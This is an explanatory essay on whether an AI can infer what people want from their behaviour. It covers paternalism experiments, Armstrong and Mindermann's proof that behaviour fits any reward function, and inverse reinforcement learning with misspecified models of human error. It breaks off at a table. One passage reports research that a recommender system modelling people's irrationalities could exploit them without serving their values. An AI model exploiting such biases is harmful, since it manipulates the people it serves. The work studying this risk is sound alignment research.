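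Imagining oneself in the other person's position may not help much. In 25 experiments published in 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley found that telling people to take someone else's perspective did not generally make them better at judging that person's thoughts, feelings or preferences, but talking to the person did. The first result fits the tired observers, who misjudged the fresh workers' position even though they had recently been in it. The experiments also suggest that the smoker's friend is more likely to be right if they have discussed smoking than if the friend has only imagined what it is like.

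### Choosing on someone else's behalf

People who try to help others with their mistakes also have ideas about how others should live. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021) examined whether concern about mistakes or these ideas matter more when people restrict someone else's options. Participants, called choice architects, decided which of three payment plans another person could choose. In one set, the plans were nothing now and €15 in six months, €2 now and €9 later, or €4 now and €2 later. Although the architects could also send advice, 15% withheld the middle plan and 31% withheld the most impatient one, generally believing this would help.

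If the architects were trying to protect others from temptation, they should have interfered less when all the payments were delayed, but they imposed slightly more patience. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, whether or not present bias had caused it.

Ambuehl and colleagues also found that patient architects imposed more patience on others, as if they wanted others to live up to their own ideals. If impatient architects had wished they could resist the quick money and assumed that others shared this weakness, they would have removed it from other people's options. The least patient architects would then have been among the strictest. Outside the experiment, participants who drank little alcohol were more likely to favour higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

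The architects did take some account of what the other person wanted. They imposed substantially more patience on people who described themselves as impatient and unhappy about it than on people who were content with their impatience. An observer of the smoker has to make the same distinction, but here people had told the architects whether they were content with their impatience.

When the architects had to guess what other people would choose, they overestimated how similar those choices would be to their own. As a result, patient and impatient architects expected their restrictions to affect people about equally often, although the patient ones had set stricter limits. Ambuehl and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were misguided even when judged by the architects' own aims.

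In *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024), choosers picked between a safe €15 and a lottery worth €16 on average, sometimes without knowing the odds. Another person, the architect, could let the chooser decide or impose one of the two options. The rate of intervention fell by more than 60% when the chooser knew the odds, so people treat ignorance as a reason to trust a choice less.

In one version, the chooser didn't know the odds, but Grossmann told the architect what the chooser would have picked with full information. An architect who wanted only to correct the chooser's mistake could have imposed that option. Those who intervened leaned towards it, but their own preference influenced them about as much. They also imposed the safe option more readily than the lottery. When architect and chooser both preferred the safe €15, the architect imposed it 80% of the time, but when both preferred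 the lottery, the architect imposed the lottery only 52% of the time. Perhaps architects didn't want to be responsible if the chooser lost the lottery.

A restriction is therefore weak evidence of what the architect thinks the other person wants. Question wording also matters when researchers collect human judgements about other people's mistakes. "What does this person want?" and "What should this person have?" may get different answers, and someone who knows the answer to the first may still give their own preference in reply to the second.

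### When there is nothing to check against

People seem to allow most readily for ignorance, as they did with the student looking for a Mexican food truck and the chooser who didn't know the odds. They can also predict procrastination fairly well, at least for a group, in a familiar setting, and when asked about it directly. When others exaggerate their virtues, people know to be suspicious but adjust only crudely. They are bad at judging someone who is in a state they are not in themselves, even if they have just left that state.

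Ignorance is also the easiest error to check. Grossmann could tell choosers the odds and see what they picked, which is a reasonable measure of what uninformed choosers would have wanted. Brownback and colleagues could compare claims with real donations.

With temptation, researchers have no equivalent way to measure what people really want. Fedyk could measure how many rounds people planned and how many they chose on the day, but an observer could predict both numbers perfectly without knowing which one reflected what people wanted. Calling the difference an error requires the normative assumption that the plan was right. Someone who planned 30 rounds and did 26 may have been weak-willed, or may have planned too much because they had forgotten how boring the task was. Asking them doesn't necessarily settle it, because they may give one answer beforehand and another during the task. Similarly,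 researchers can check whether a friend correctly predicts the smoker's next cigarette, but not whether the friend is right about what the smoker really wants.

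## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors, and what shared human judgement adds

In 2015, Christiano, who outlined the plan for an AI that infers its user's preferences, posed an extreme version of this difficulty, which he called the *easy goal inference problem*. An observer with unlimited computing power has a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that person wants. The smoker's table would include whether they light up after every possible dinner, what they do when the shop has run out of cigarettes, and how they would answer at any hour if asked whether they wanted to quit.

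The problem is easy only in that it removes practical difficulties such as scarce data and slow computers. Christiano still considers it wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world. A more accurate model of the smoker's behaviour doesn't help, because a perfect one would reproduce the smoking. To choose better than the smoker, a machine has to know which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. The error model provides that information, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair".

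In a narrow task such as driving across town, people act sensibly enough for a simple error model to work. Christiano doubts that this approach will work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question of what people want is badly defined than to answer it. The most principled account of what the brain optimises is probably reproductive success, which isn't what someone trying to help the smoker is looking for.

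### Any behaviour fits any wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the final version of their 2017 paper, proved that the problem has no solution without further assumptions. Like Christiano, they give the observer the person's complete policy. The observer has to explain it with a planner and a reward function that fit together:

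planner(reward function) = policy

For any policy and any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. This proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. Judging from behaviour alone, someone who smokes after every meal could therefore want to smoke, to quit, or to spend their life collecting stamps.

Conversely, for any planner that can produce the policy, some reward function makes it do so. An observer who assumes noisy rationality gets a definite answer only because that assumption has already fixed the planner.

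Even a single choice can have very different explanations. Suppose the smoker can either smoke or abstain, and their policy is always to smoke. The table gives three explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, along with the friend's explanation, which uses the same figures for craving as before.

| Explanation | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
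| Indifference | 0 | 0 | Smokes, whatever the values |
| Perfect pursuit | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher value |
| Perfect pursuit of the opposite | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower value |
| Craving | 0 | 0.8 | Adds 3 to smoking, then takes the higher value |

All four predict the same behaviour, but they call for different kinds of help. Under perfect pursuit, a helper should buy the smoker cigarettes. Under indifference, it doesn't matter what the helper does. Perfect pursuit of the opposite seems to get this smoker right, but only because it assumes that people always act against what they want, which also implies that someone who looks both ways before crossing the road wants to be run over.

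Bayes' rule doesn't help the observer choose, because the likelihood of the policy depends on which planners the observer considers plausible:

P(policy | wants) = Σ P(policy | wants, planner) × P(planner)

The sum runs over all possible planners. Each explanation in the table gives the observed policy a probability of 1, so an observer who starts with even odds between perfect pursuit and craving still has even odds after seeing everything the smoker would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

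Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Even when the observer knows that the planner is noisily rational, many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe how to turn one into another:

new reward = old reward + discount × expected h(next situation) − h(current situation)

Here h can be any function that gives each situation a number, and the discount is the weight on the next step. This is rather like paying someone a bonus for arriving home and charging them for leaving. Over time the additions cancel out, except for an amount that depends only on where the person started, so their behaviour doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that more data from the same environment can't remove this ambiguity. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, watching a person who chooses perfectly in enough different environments can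 remove it, but no number of environments will reveal an unknown planner.

How much an observer can learn about someone's preferences from their behaviour depends on what the observer assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that this person's choices become nearly as good as the best fixed strategy over time, the observer can infer the person's preferred action in each situation, but nothing general about how they rank the other actions. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can learn much more, but that assumption is less realistic for a learner, because it requires them to know the value of every action precisely.

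### What a wrong guess can cost

A helper who doesn't know the planner has no safe compromise. Suppose the helper decides on each of ten days whether to buy cigarettes. Either the smoker gets 1 unit of value from each day with cigarettes and nothing from each day without, or the reverse. The helper's *regret* is how far the smoker's total falls short of the best possible total. If the helper buys cigarettes on x days, the regret is 10 − x in one case and x in the other. The two add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Buying cigarettes on five days guarantees a regret of 5, which is still half the regret of the worst possible helper.

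Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the general result for machines that receive an unreliable reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to unreliable behaviour. The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image, in which every value v between 0 and 1 becomes 1 − v. Over t steps, let M be the best possible total under the original reward function, m the worst, and G the total that the helper's policy achieves. Under the mirror image the helper gets t − G and the best possible total is t − m, so the two regrets are

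M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These two regrets add up to M − m, the regret of the worst possible policy, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. Applying this to the reward function with the largest gap between M and m shows that no policy can guarantee a regret below half of the worst case. A typical guess may have lower regret than this. A helper with good reason to think one reward function more likely than its mirror image can do better on average, but that reason must come from something other than behaviour.

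Knowing that errors are rare isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues constructed worlds in which at most two places give a misleading reward signal, but the machine can't determine which ones. In a world with 100 suspect places, a machine given this information and reasoning by Bayes' rule can still settle permanently in a place worth 0.01 per step when another is worth 1.

One remedy they explore is to let the machine learn about one situation while it is in another. For the smoker, this might mean asking about cigarettes on a calm morning when there are none in the house. But the machine then has to trust what the smoker says in the morning more than the choice to smoke in the evening, and that is a normative assumption.

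### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann examined whether preferring the simplest explanation would help separate wants from errors. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits the policy also describes it, because running the explanation's planner on its reward function produces the policy. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. The degenerate explanations can't be much longer than that description, because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. If the shortest description of the smoker's policy takes a million bits, and the instruction to run the planner and the extra code each take at most 100 bits, then every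 explanation needs at least 999,900 bits and the degenerate ones need at most 1,000,100.

Simplicity also can't reliably distinguish an explanation from its mirror image. In the mirror image of the craving explanation, the smoker prefers smoking by 0.8, but their planner reverses their preferences before adding 3 for craving. They still smoke every time, and the program is only a couple of minus signs longer.

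These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the craving explanation has the code 0 and every other explanation has an enormously long code, but they would need to know the right answer first. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or picking the highest value take little code. They acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

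Explanations of comparable length can also differ greatly in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference shifts the odds by a factor of about 1,000. In a reasonable language, an explanation and its mirror image differ in length by only a few bits, but either could be the shorter one. An observer might therefore become quite confident in one of them because of a quirk of the language.

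Simplicity favours the degenerate explanations over the sensible one only if the sensible one is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour without finding one.

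The conjecture could still be false. If the smoker's brain does combine a wish to quit with a craving, that combination might be the shortest description of their behaviour. Even the indifferent planner would then have to contain it to produce the behaviour, and a search for short programs would find the sensible explanation first. The difficulty of finding a sensible explanation shows that it is complicated, but the argument depends on whether it is more complicated than people's behaviour, which is complicated too.

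Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the degenerate explanations, since the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy. However, machine-learning researchers usually encourage simplicity by means other than minimising program length. In his introduction to Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Rohin Shah notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to those methods, although he thinks it suggests they would fail too.

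### Reading the smoker's mind, and other ways round the proof

A brain scan alone would not show what someone wants, because the parts of a brain have no labels and someone has to interpret them. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player called Alice, who has a hand that almost nothing can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in, either because her cards make her think she will win and she wants the money, or because Bob's confidence makes her think he will win and she wants to flatter him by losing. These wants are opposite, but both fit what she does. If Alice were a computer program, her code would show whether she was judging by her cards or by Bob's confidence, provided the reader knew what each variable stood for.

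Even if we fully understand an agent's program, we may be unable to tell what the agent wants. Armstrong describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which the agent presses a second button. The switch may have forced the agent to abandon what it wanted, freed it to do what it had wanted all along, or changed what it wants, and nothing in the program favours one of these descriptions over the others.

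In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argued that a few obvious constraints might be enough to rule out bad explanations of behaviour. That morning, the reader had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Any explanation in which they would have preferred the stabbing is plainly wrong, so this one ordinary event eliminates many dangerous explanations. Armstrong agreed that such examples rule out the degenerate explanations, but replied that a huge number of bad ones would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to writing the right answer by hand. The reader thought that enough examples might still make the bad explanations rare.

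Neither proved how many assumptions it would take, but both accepted that interpreting behaviour requires some. The sandwich is evidence only to someone who already believes that people generally don't want to stab themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions will let an observer infer the rest from enough data. Shah and colleagues tested this approach in 2019 with machine-learned planners.

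### Borrowing the way people read each other

The proof applies to human observers too, yet people judge what others want all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation.

Armstrong developed this idea in *Humans interpreting humans* (2019). Almost everyone would agree that a man who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong explains this agreement by saying that "natural selection is lazy". People have similar mental machinery for interpreting others, and they use much of it to interpret themselves, so a person's view of their own wants tends to match what other people think they want.

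Armstrong proposes adopting this as an explicit normative assumption: one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person's actual preferences and rationality. The friend's opinion then counts as evidence about the smoker's planner, which the smoking alone cannot provide. If the friend finds it absurd that someone might try to do the opposite of everything they want, the observer can give that planner a very low prior probability.

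Researchers already rely on this assumption, often without saying so. They choose scenarios and adjust their models until the agent's wants and mistakes look human. Armstrong does not object, but thinks they should recognise that they are projecting their own judgements onto the agent, not looking for correct settings as they would when tuning an image classifier.

The evidence for shared machinery is mostly everyday agreement and a plausible story about evolution, but similar upbringing could also produce much of that agreement. Whether the friend inherited or learned the ability to form an opinion may not matter for choosing an assumption, because the opinion could be informative either way. The difference matters more for a machine, which can learn what people learned from experience but may lack whatever they inherited.

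### Dennett's lectern and Armstrong's superintelligence

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes the *intentional stance*, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises this downwards where necessary. The observer also assumes by default that people want things like food, comfort and survival, and needs a special explanation to attribute a bizarre or harmful desire to someone. This rules out the possibility that people perfectly pursue the opposite of what they want, because most of their desires would then be harmful.

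Dennett holds that the intentional stance is justified when it improves predictions. A lectern behaves as if it rationally wanted to stay where it is, but describing it this way is useless because we already knew it would stay put and chose the desire to match. Assuming that a smoker pursues their wants perfectly is useless for the same reason. The observer records everything the smoker does and then adds that the smoker wanted to do it, which doesn't improve predictions.

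Describing people by what they want lets observers predict a great deal from little information. In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the telephone repeats her husband's news that he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. Martians who predicted this only by calculating the motion of every particle would miss a real pattern in human behaviour. Dennett therefore considers beliefs and desires objective, although only someone who takes the intentional stance can see them. But when people deceive or contradict themselves, he thinks there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe or want.

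An observer who has seen only a few of the smoker's choices therefore has a good reason to prefer the craving explanation to perfect pursuit, because it may predict the thrown-away packets before the observer sees them. But the mirror image of the craving explanation predicts the packets equally well, so predictive success gives no reason to prefer the craving explanation to its mirror image.

Armstrong makes a related distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (2019). People take what he calls the *preference stance* to work out what someone wants and help them get it, and the best explanation of behaviour for this purpose may not be the best for predicting it. A superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view it "would not be wrong".

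Armstrong also explains why people think they predict others better by attributing wants and biases to them. People's goals, their understanding of themselves and their expectations of others evolved together, so this is the easiest way for a human to make predictions. It could be unnecessarily complicated for an AI without the same machinery.

In the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a reader called Veedrac objected that Armstrong was confusing preferences with the numbers used to represent them. Veedrac argued that temperature scales are arbitrary, and could even give hotter things lower numbers, but some things really are hotter than others. Similarly, anyone who thought Veedrac would prefer a life of agony to a happy one would be factually mistaken. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us. He said this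 didn't worry him, because people can use their own empathy and reflection "to define, to some extent, our preferences".

Veedrac's example relies on experience as well as behaviour. Agony feels bad, and the proof doesn't rule out that this feeling determines what someone prefers. But an observer who sees only behaviour would still have to assume which behaviour goes with agony. Feelings are also a less decisive guide to what the smoker wants, because the relief of a cigarette and the regret afterwards are both real.

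### Angry storms and wicked neighbours

Because people judge motives in similar ways, they can also make the same mistakes. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, Armstrong points out that people see motives in the wind, the stars and the stock market. He suspects that weakening this tendency to see motives would reduce such mistakes but make people worse at understanding each other. The tendency also leads people to misjudge other humans. For instance, they often see a rival group as united and deliberately evil when its members actually disagree among themselves.

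Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a friend would say that a smoker wants to quit in 80% of cases where this is true and 30% of cases where it is false. If the odds start out even, one friend saying so raises them to 80/30, or about 2.7 to 1. Ten friends who judged independently and all said so would raise them to about 18,000 to 1. But if all ten share the same machinery and make the same mistakes, the other nine opinions add no evidence, and the odds stay at about 2.7 to 1. Armstrong expects people to agree because they share this machinery, so their agreement should be given less weight.

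People can discover some of these mistakes. Meteorology predicts storms better than theories about angry gods, and someone who gets to know the rival group will hear its members argue.

Where people disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. When the psychologist Joan Miller compared explanations of the same behaviour in 1984, Americans tended to point to the person's character and Indians to the circumstances. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann cite both as evidence that any particular way of separating wants from errors reflects the person using it. Even people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

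### Doorknobs, flooping and wanting

If people's judgements supply the missing assumptions, a machine might be able to learn them from examples. A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* argued that it could do so without any special mechanism. People learn what a doorknob is by meeting several and noticing what they have in common. A new factory worker might likewise learn what "flooping" means by watching a colleague use the word to describe machines. A flooping machine usually makes a certain noise, often has a loose belt, and sometimes has a gear out of place. Nobody gives the worker a definition, and even the colleague is sometimes unsure whether a machine is flooping.

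The commenter thinks aliens could learn about wanting in the same way, even if their own motives and biases were nothing like ours. They would first study a lot of unlabelled information about people, then see labelled examples of people who want to take a walk, braid their hair or be accepted by others. Eventually they would form a general concept of wanting much like ours, at least in ordinary cases.

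Armstrong disagreed. He wrote that doorknobs exist in the world, even if the category has fuzzy edges, whereas goals are interpretations that people place on agents. Someone who knew every physical fact about the universe would still find two very different interpretations equally valid. The commenter replied that the proof is about fitting behaviour to a mathematical model of an agent with a reward function, which is a different task from learning a loose everyday category from labelled examples.

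The commenter seems right that the proof doesn't rule this out, because the observer in the proof never receives the labels. But the people who supply the labels have already decided what counts as a want, so this method still gives the machine normative assumptions, without anyone having to write them down. The disagreement may therefore be narrower than it looked. Armstrong is right that behaviour alone doesn't contain the concept of a want, and the commenter may be right that a machine can learn it from people.

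The uncertain cases are a bigger problem. The commenter accepts that people asked about someone's motivation in an odd case might ask what exactly the question means. Alice can leave a doubtful case of flooping undecided, but a machine that helps the smoker has to decide whether to buy the cigarettes. Clear examples of people who want to take a walk won't necessarily settle what someone wants when they light a cigarette they swore that morning not to smoke.

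Learning wants from labels may also be safer than learning about errors. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled a recommendation system with different amounts of information about people's values, biases and behaviour. They concluded that knowing people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowing their values, because a system can use the irrationalities to exploit people without giving them anything they value. An accurate model of the smoker's cravings would be as useful for selling cigarettes as for helping the smoker quit. Gorman and Armstrong therefore recommend learning values directly instead of learning biases and then using them to infer values from behaviour. But people still have to allow for the craving when they judge whether to label the smoker as wanting to quit.

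### Evidence about wants, or part of what wants are

Armstrong describes human judgement in two ways that are easy to confuse. In *Humans interpreting humans*, one person's model of another is evidence of what the other wants. In the exchange with Veedrac, human judgement partly defines what a person wants. The philosopher Crispin Wright drew a similar distinction using Plato's *Euthyphro*, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions. Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious, whereas Euthyphro thinks they are pious because the gods love them.

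If the friend's judgement is only evidence, it can be wrong, and so can everyone else's. To weigh that evidence, an observer needs figures like the 80% and 30% above, but in cases of temptation, researchers have no independent check they could use to get them.

If human judgement defines what people want, the observer no longer needs error rates. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995) gives the general form of such a definition, in which a quality like redness is a disposition to produce certain responses in certain beings under certain conditions. A definition of wanting would have to specify which observers count, what they must know, and whether they must have spoken to the smoker. If it carelessly relied on the judgement of a society where nobody believes that anyone could sincerely enjoy smoking, a contented smoker there would want to quit by definition.

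In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore object to a similar view about beliefs, that people attribute to others whatever they themselves would believe in the same circumstances. A three-year-old who hears a parent discussing a philosophical distinction can correctly think that the parent has beliefs the child couldn't express. What the parent believes surely doesn't depend on what the child can say. Similarly, someone might want something that nobody around them can imagine wanting.

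Luzon, in *The Euthyphro Challenge in Metasemantics*, argues that views of this kind also reverse the order of explanation. Intuitively, a mental state plays its role in someone's life partly because of what it is about, not the other way round. The smoker throws away the packets because they want to quit. If wanting to quit consists partly in how others would interpret that act, it is harder to see how the desire could have caused the act.

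An intermediate view is that what someone wants depends on what well-informed people, including that person, would conclude after careful thought. On this view, everyday opinions are evidence of what they would conclude, but the whole society could still be wrong about the contented smoker, since people might change their minds if they listened to the smoker properly. Researchers could partly check this by telling observers more, letting them talk to the smoker, and seeing whether their judgements converge. But someone still has to choose what counts as careful thought and when to ask the smoker, whose answer may differ before and after a cigarette.

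The choice affects how engineers should treat disagreement in their data. Suppose nine people label the smoker as wanting to smoke, and a tenth, who has seen the thrown-away packets, disagrees. If wants are whatever most people say they are, a machine should learn to give the majority's answer. If the labels are evidence of what the smoker wants, the machine should give the tenth person's label more weight, because that person knows more.

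## Reward learning with error models written by hand

Engineers can write down a particular error and build it into the observer. They still have to decide what counts as an error, so the normative assumption comes from them. After that, the observer follows a fixed recipe:

1. List the reward functions the person might have.
2. For each one, simulate someone who has that reward function and makes the specified error.
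3. Calculate how likely the simulated person would be to do what the real person did.
4. Combine these likelihoods with the prior by Bayes' rule.

Evans and colleagues' restaurant model works this way, but a single choice is enough to show how the recipe changes what an observer learns.

### A treat now or health later

Suppose someone chooses between a treat worth *a* now and better health worth *h* later. Their present-bias factor is 0.5, so when they choose, they value the health at *h*/2.

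| Choice | Conclusion if the observer assumes rationality | Conclusion if the observer allows for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | a > h | a > h/2 |
| Health | h > a | h > 2a |

Because of the bias, the person might have taken the treat even if health mattered more to them, so taking it is weaker evidence of what they want than it seems. Choosing health is stronger evidence, because they chose it despite the bias. An observer who merely down-weighted this person's choices would treat both as weaker evidence and so underrate the choice of health.

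A biased person's choices can even reveal more than a rational person's, depending on which wants the observer is trying to tell apart. Suppose the treat is worth 10 and health could be worth anything from 0 to 40. A rational person's choice narrows the value of health to between 0 and 10 or between 10 and 40, which leaves a range of 25 on average. The biased person chooses health only if it is worth more than 20, so either choice leaves a range of 20. But if health could be worth at most 20, the biased person would always take the treat and the observer would learn nothing from the choice.

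Ignoring the person's error can be worse than not watching at all. Suppose health is equally likely to be worth 5, 15 or 25, and the person takes the treat. The table shows what two observers conclude if both allow for random noise with β = 1.

| Value of health | Before the choice | After, ignoring the bias | After, allowing for the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 15 | 33% | 0.7% | 46% |
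| 25 | 33% | Almost 0% | 4% |

If health is really worth 15, the observer who ignores the bias began by giving that value a one-in-three chance and has now almost ruled it out.

### Biased planners in simulated worlds

Chan, Critch and Dragan studied both effects in *Human irrationality*. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead:

value of a situation = highest expected (reward + discount × value of the next situation)

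Here "highest" means the highest over all available actions. A rational planner applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. Chan and colleagues made biased planners by changing one part of the formula at a time.

| Error | Change to the formula |
|---|---|
| Random noise | The person doesn't always take the best action |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
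| Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely than they are |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than gains of the same size |
| Focus on the peak | The best moment counts, instead of the total |
| Short-sightedness | Later rewards count for too little, or for nothing beyond a certain number of steps |

They then generated 20 random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the exact error watched up to 30 steps of behaviour. For every error except loss aversion, at least one strength let this observer identify the reward function better than an equally well-informed observer of a rational person, but many other strengths made inference worse. One of the most helpful settings belongs to the "illusion of control" family, though despite its name, the simulated person at that setting thinks outcomes are more random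 than they are.

A driving simulation shows how a driver's error can help an observer infer what the driver wants. The driver wants to change lanes, and the observer has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between two other cars whatever the weight, so the observer can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. Drivers who plan only three steps ahead also merge if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they overtake by going off the road. In that case the observer typically gives the correct weight a probability of about 50%.

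Random noise can help for a similar reason. A rational person who prefers tea always chooses it, however slight the preference, while someone who chooses noisily picks it more often the stronger the preference. An observer can then infer the strength of the preference from how often the person chooses tea, but only if the observer already knows β.

When the observer wrongly assumed noisy rationality, inference could be worse than sticking with the prior, as in the treat example. A roughly correct model of the error recovered much of the loss. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of error but not its strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. In the treat example, an observer who thinks the present-bias factor is 0.7 when it is actually 0.5 assigns 27% probability to the true value of health. That is below the initial 33%, but far above the 0.7% that results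 from assuming noisy rationality.

### How accurate the error model has to be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small mistake in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause a large mistake in the inferred reward function. They proved that when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a model can match someone's behaviour arbitrarily closely and still lead to a badly wrong reward function.

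The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behaviour is chosen to fit the data. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, leaning towards 0 under one reward function and towards 1 under another. The observer sees one choice very close to 1 and infers the second reward function. But the person may have the first, plus a quirk that makes them a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose from a tiny strip containing that number. If the strip is a trillionth wide, they still choose from it less than once in 1,000 times, so the model describes their choices almost perfectly overall, even though it is badly wrong about the one the observer saw. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly where the data do.

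They also proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between person and model

The divergence measures how differently the person and the model choose in the situations the person reaches. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error by about 30%. The number c depends on how sharply the probability of an action changes with the reward, and the limit is useful only if c isn't tiny.

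This result requires that once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found that this seemingly natural condition can fail even in a three-by-three grid, where moving up from the centre can be the best move when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

The limit also allows large errors in the inferred reward when the model is badly wrong. In the earlier example, a craving led someone to smoke on 90% of occasions despite a preference of 0.8 for abstaining. The noisy-rational model, which leaves out the craving, predicts that a person with this preference would smoke on 31% of occasions.

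In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that the reward error grew gradually as they strengthened biases such as short-sightedness. They then recorded 10 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers changed its model from near-perfect play towards how people really played.

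This shows that a better human model can help with real mistakes, but the improvement came from mixing in a policy already trained to copy the players. An engineer writing an error model by hand has no such policy. The players' reward function was also unusually simple, with only the position of the pad unknown.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that a very slightly wrong model can produce a very wrong ranking of policies. This conclusion is more pessimistic than that of Hong and colleagues, partly because the two papers measured errors differently. Hong and colleagues used the numerical distance between reward functions. By that measure, valuing smoking at 0.001 is very close to valuing it at −0.001, although the two call for opposite kinds of help, and valuing it at 1 is far from valuing it at 100, although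 both call for the same help. Skalse and Abate used a measure that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that, for nearly all models of behaviour, even a wrong discount rate can lead an observer to infer the wrong reward function. This is partly because the bonuses and charges described in the previous section cancel out over time at only one discount rate. An observer who assumes a different rate will treat some changes to the reward function as harmless when they would alter what the person should do.

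Hong and colleagues proved a milder result for discount rates, but they assumed that a single reward function fits the data best. This is plausible when only the position of a landing pad is unknown, but much less so when an observer is trying to infer everything a person wants. Little of the theory so far addresses the smoker's kind of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) focuses on three standard models, all with exponential discounting, and leaves hyperbolic discounting to future work.

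### Following a plan as it unfolds

The basic recipe can be slow because the observer has to work out in advance what someone with each possible goal would do in every situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid much of this work by assuming that the person plans only a little at a time. In their main tests, the simulated agent considered 38 possibilities on average each time it planned. The agent in Alanqary and colleagues' later model also plans a little at a time.

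The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search or SIPS, keeps a collection of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It starts with ten hypotheses for each goal. When the agent acts, the algorithm

1. extends any plan that has run out, using the same limited search as the agent;
2. gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted what happened and less to those that didn't;
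3. replaces the weakest hypotheses with copies of stronger ones once a few hold most of the weight.

Suppose an agent looking for one of three gems walks past the door that leads to the red one. If this move fits one of ten plans for reaching the red gem, three of ten for the yellow gem and six of ten for the blue gem, the probability that the agent is after the blue gem rises from 33% to about 60%.

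An optional step brings back goals that the algorithm dropped too early, or replans from the point where a hypothesis and the agent's behaviour diverged. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed this step to handle badly planned and failed attempts. But it is hard to tune, and they left it out of their tests of speed and accuracy.

In MIT CSAIL's summary of those tests, the algorithm was 75% accurate and 20 to 150 times faster than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the noisy-rational model. The detailed results vary more. In the table, accuracy is the share of cases in which the method ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the agent's path.

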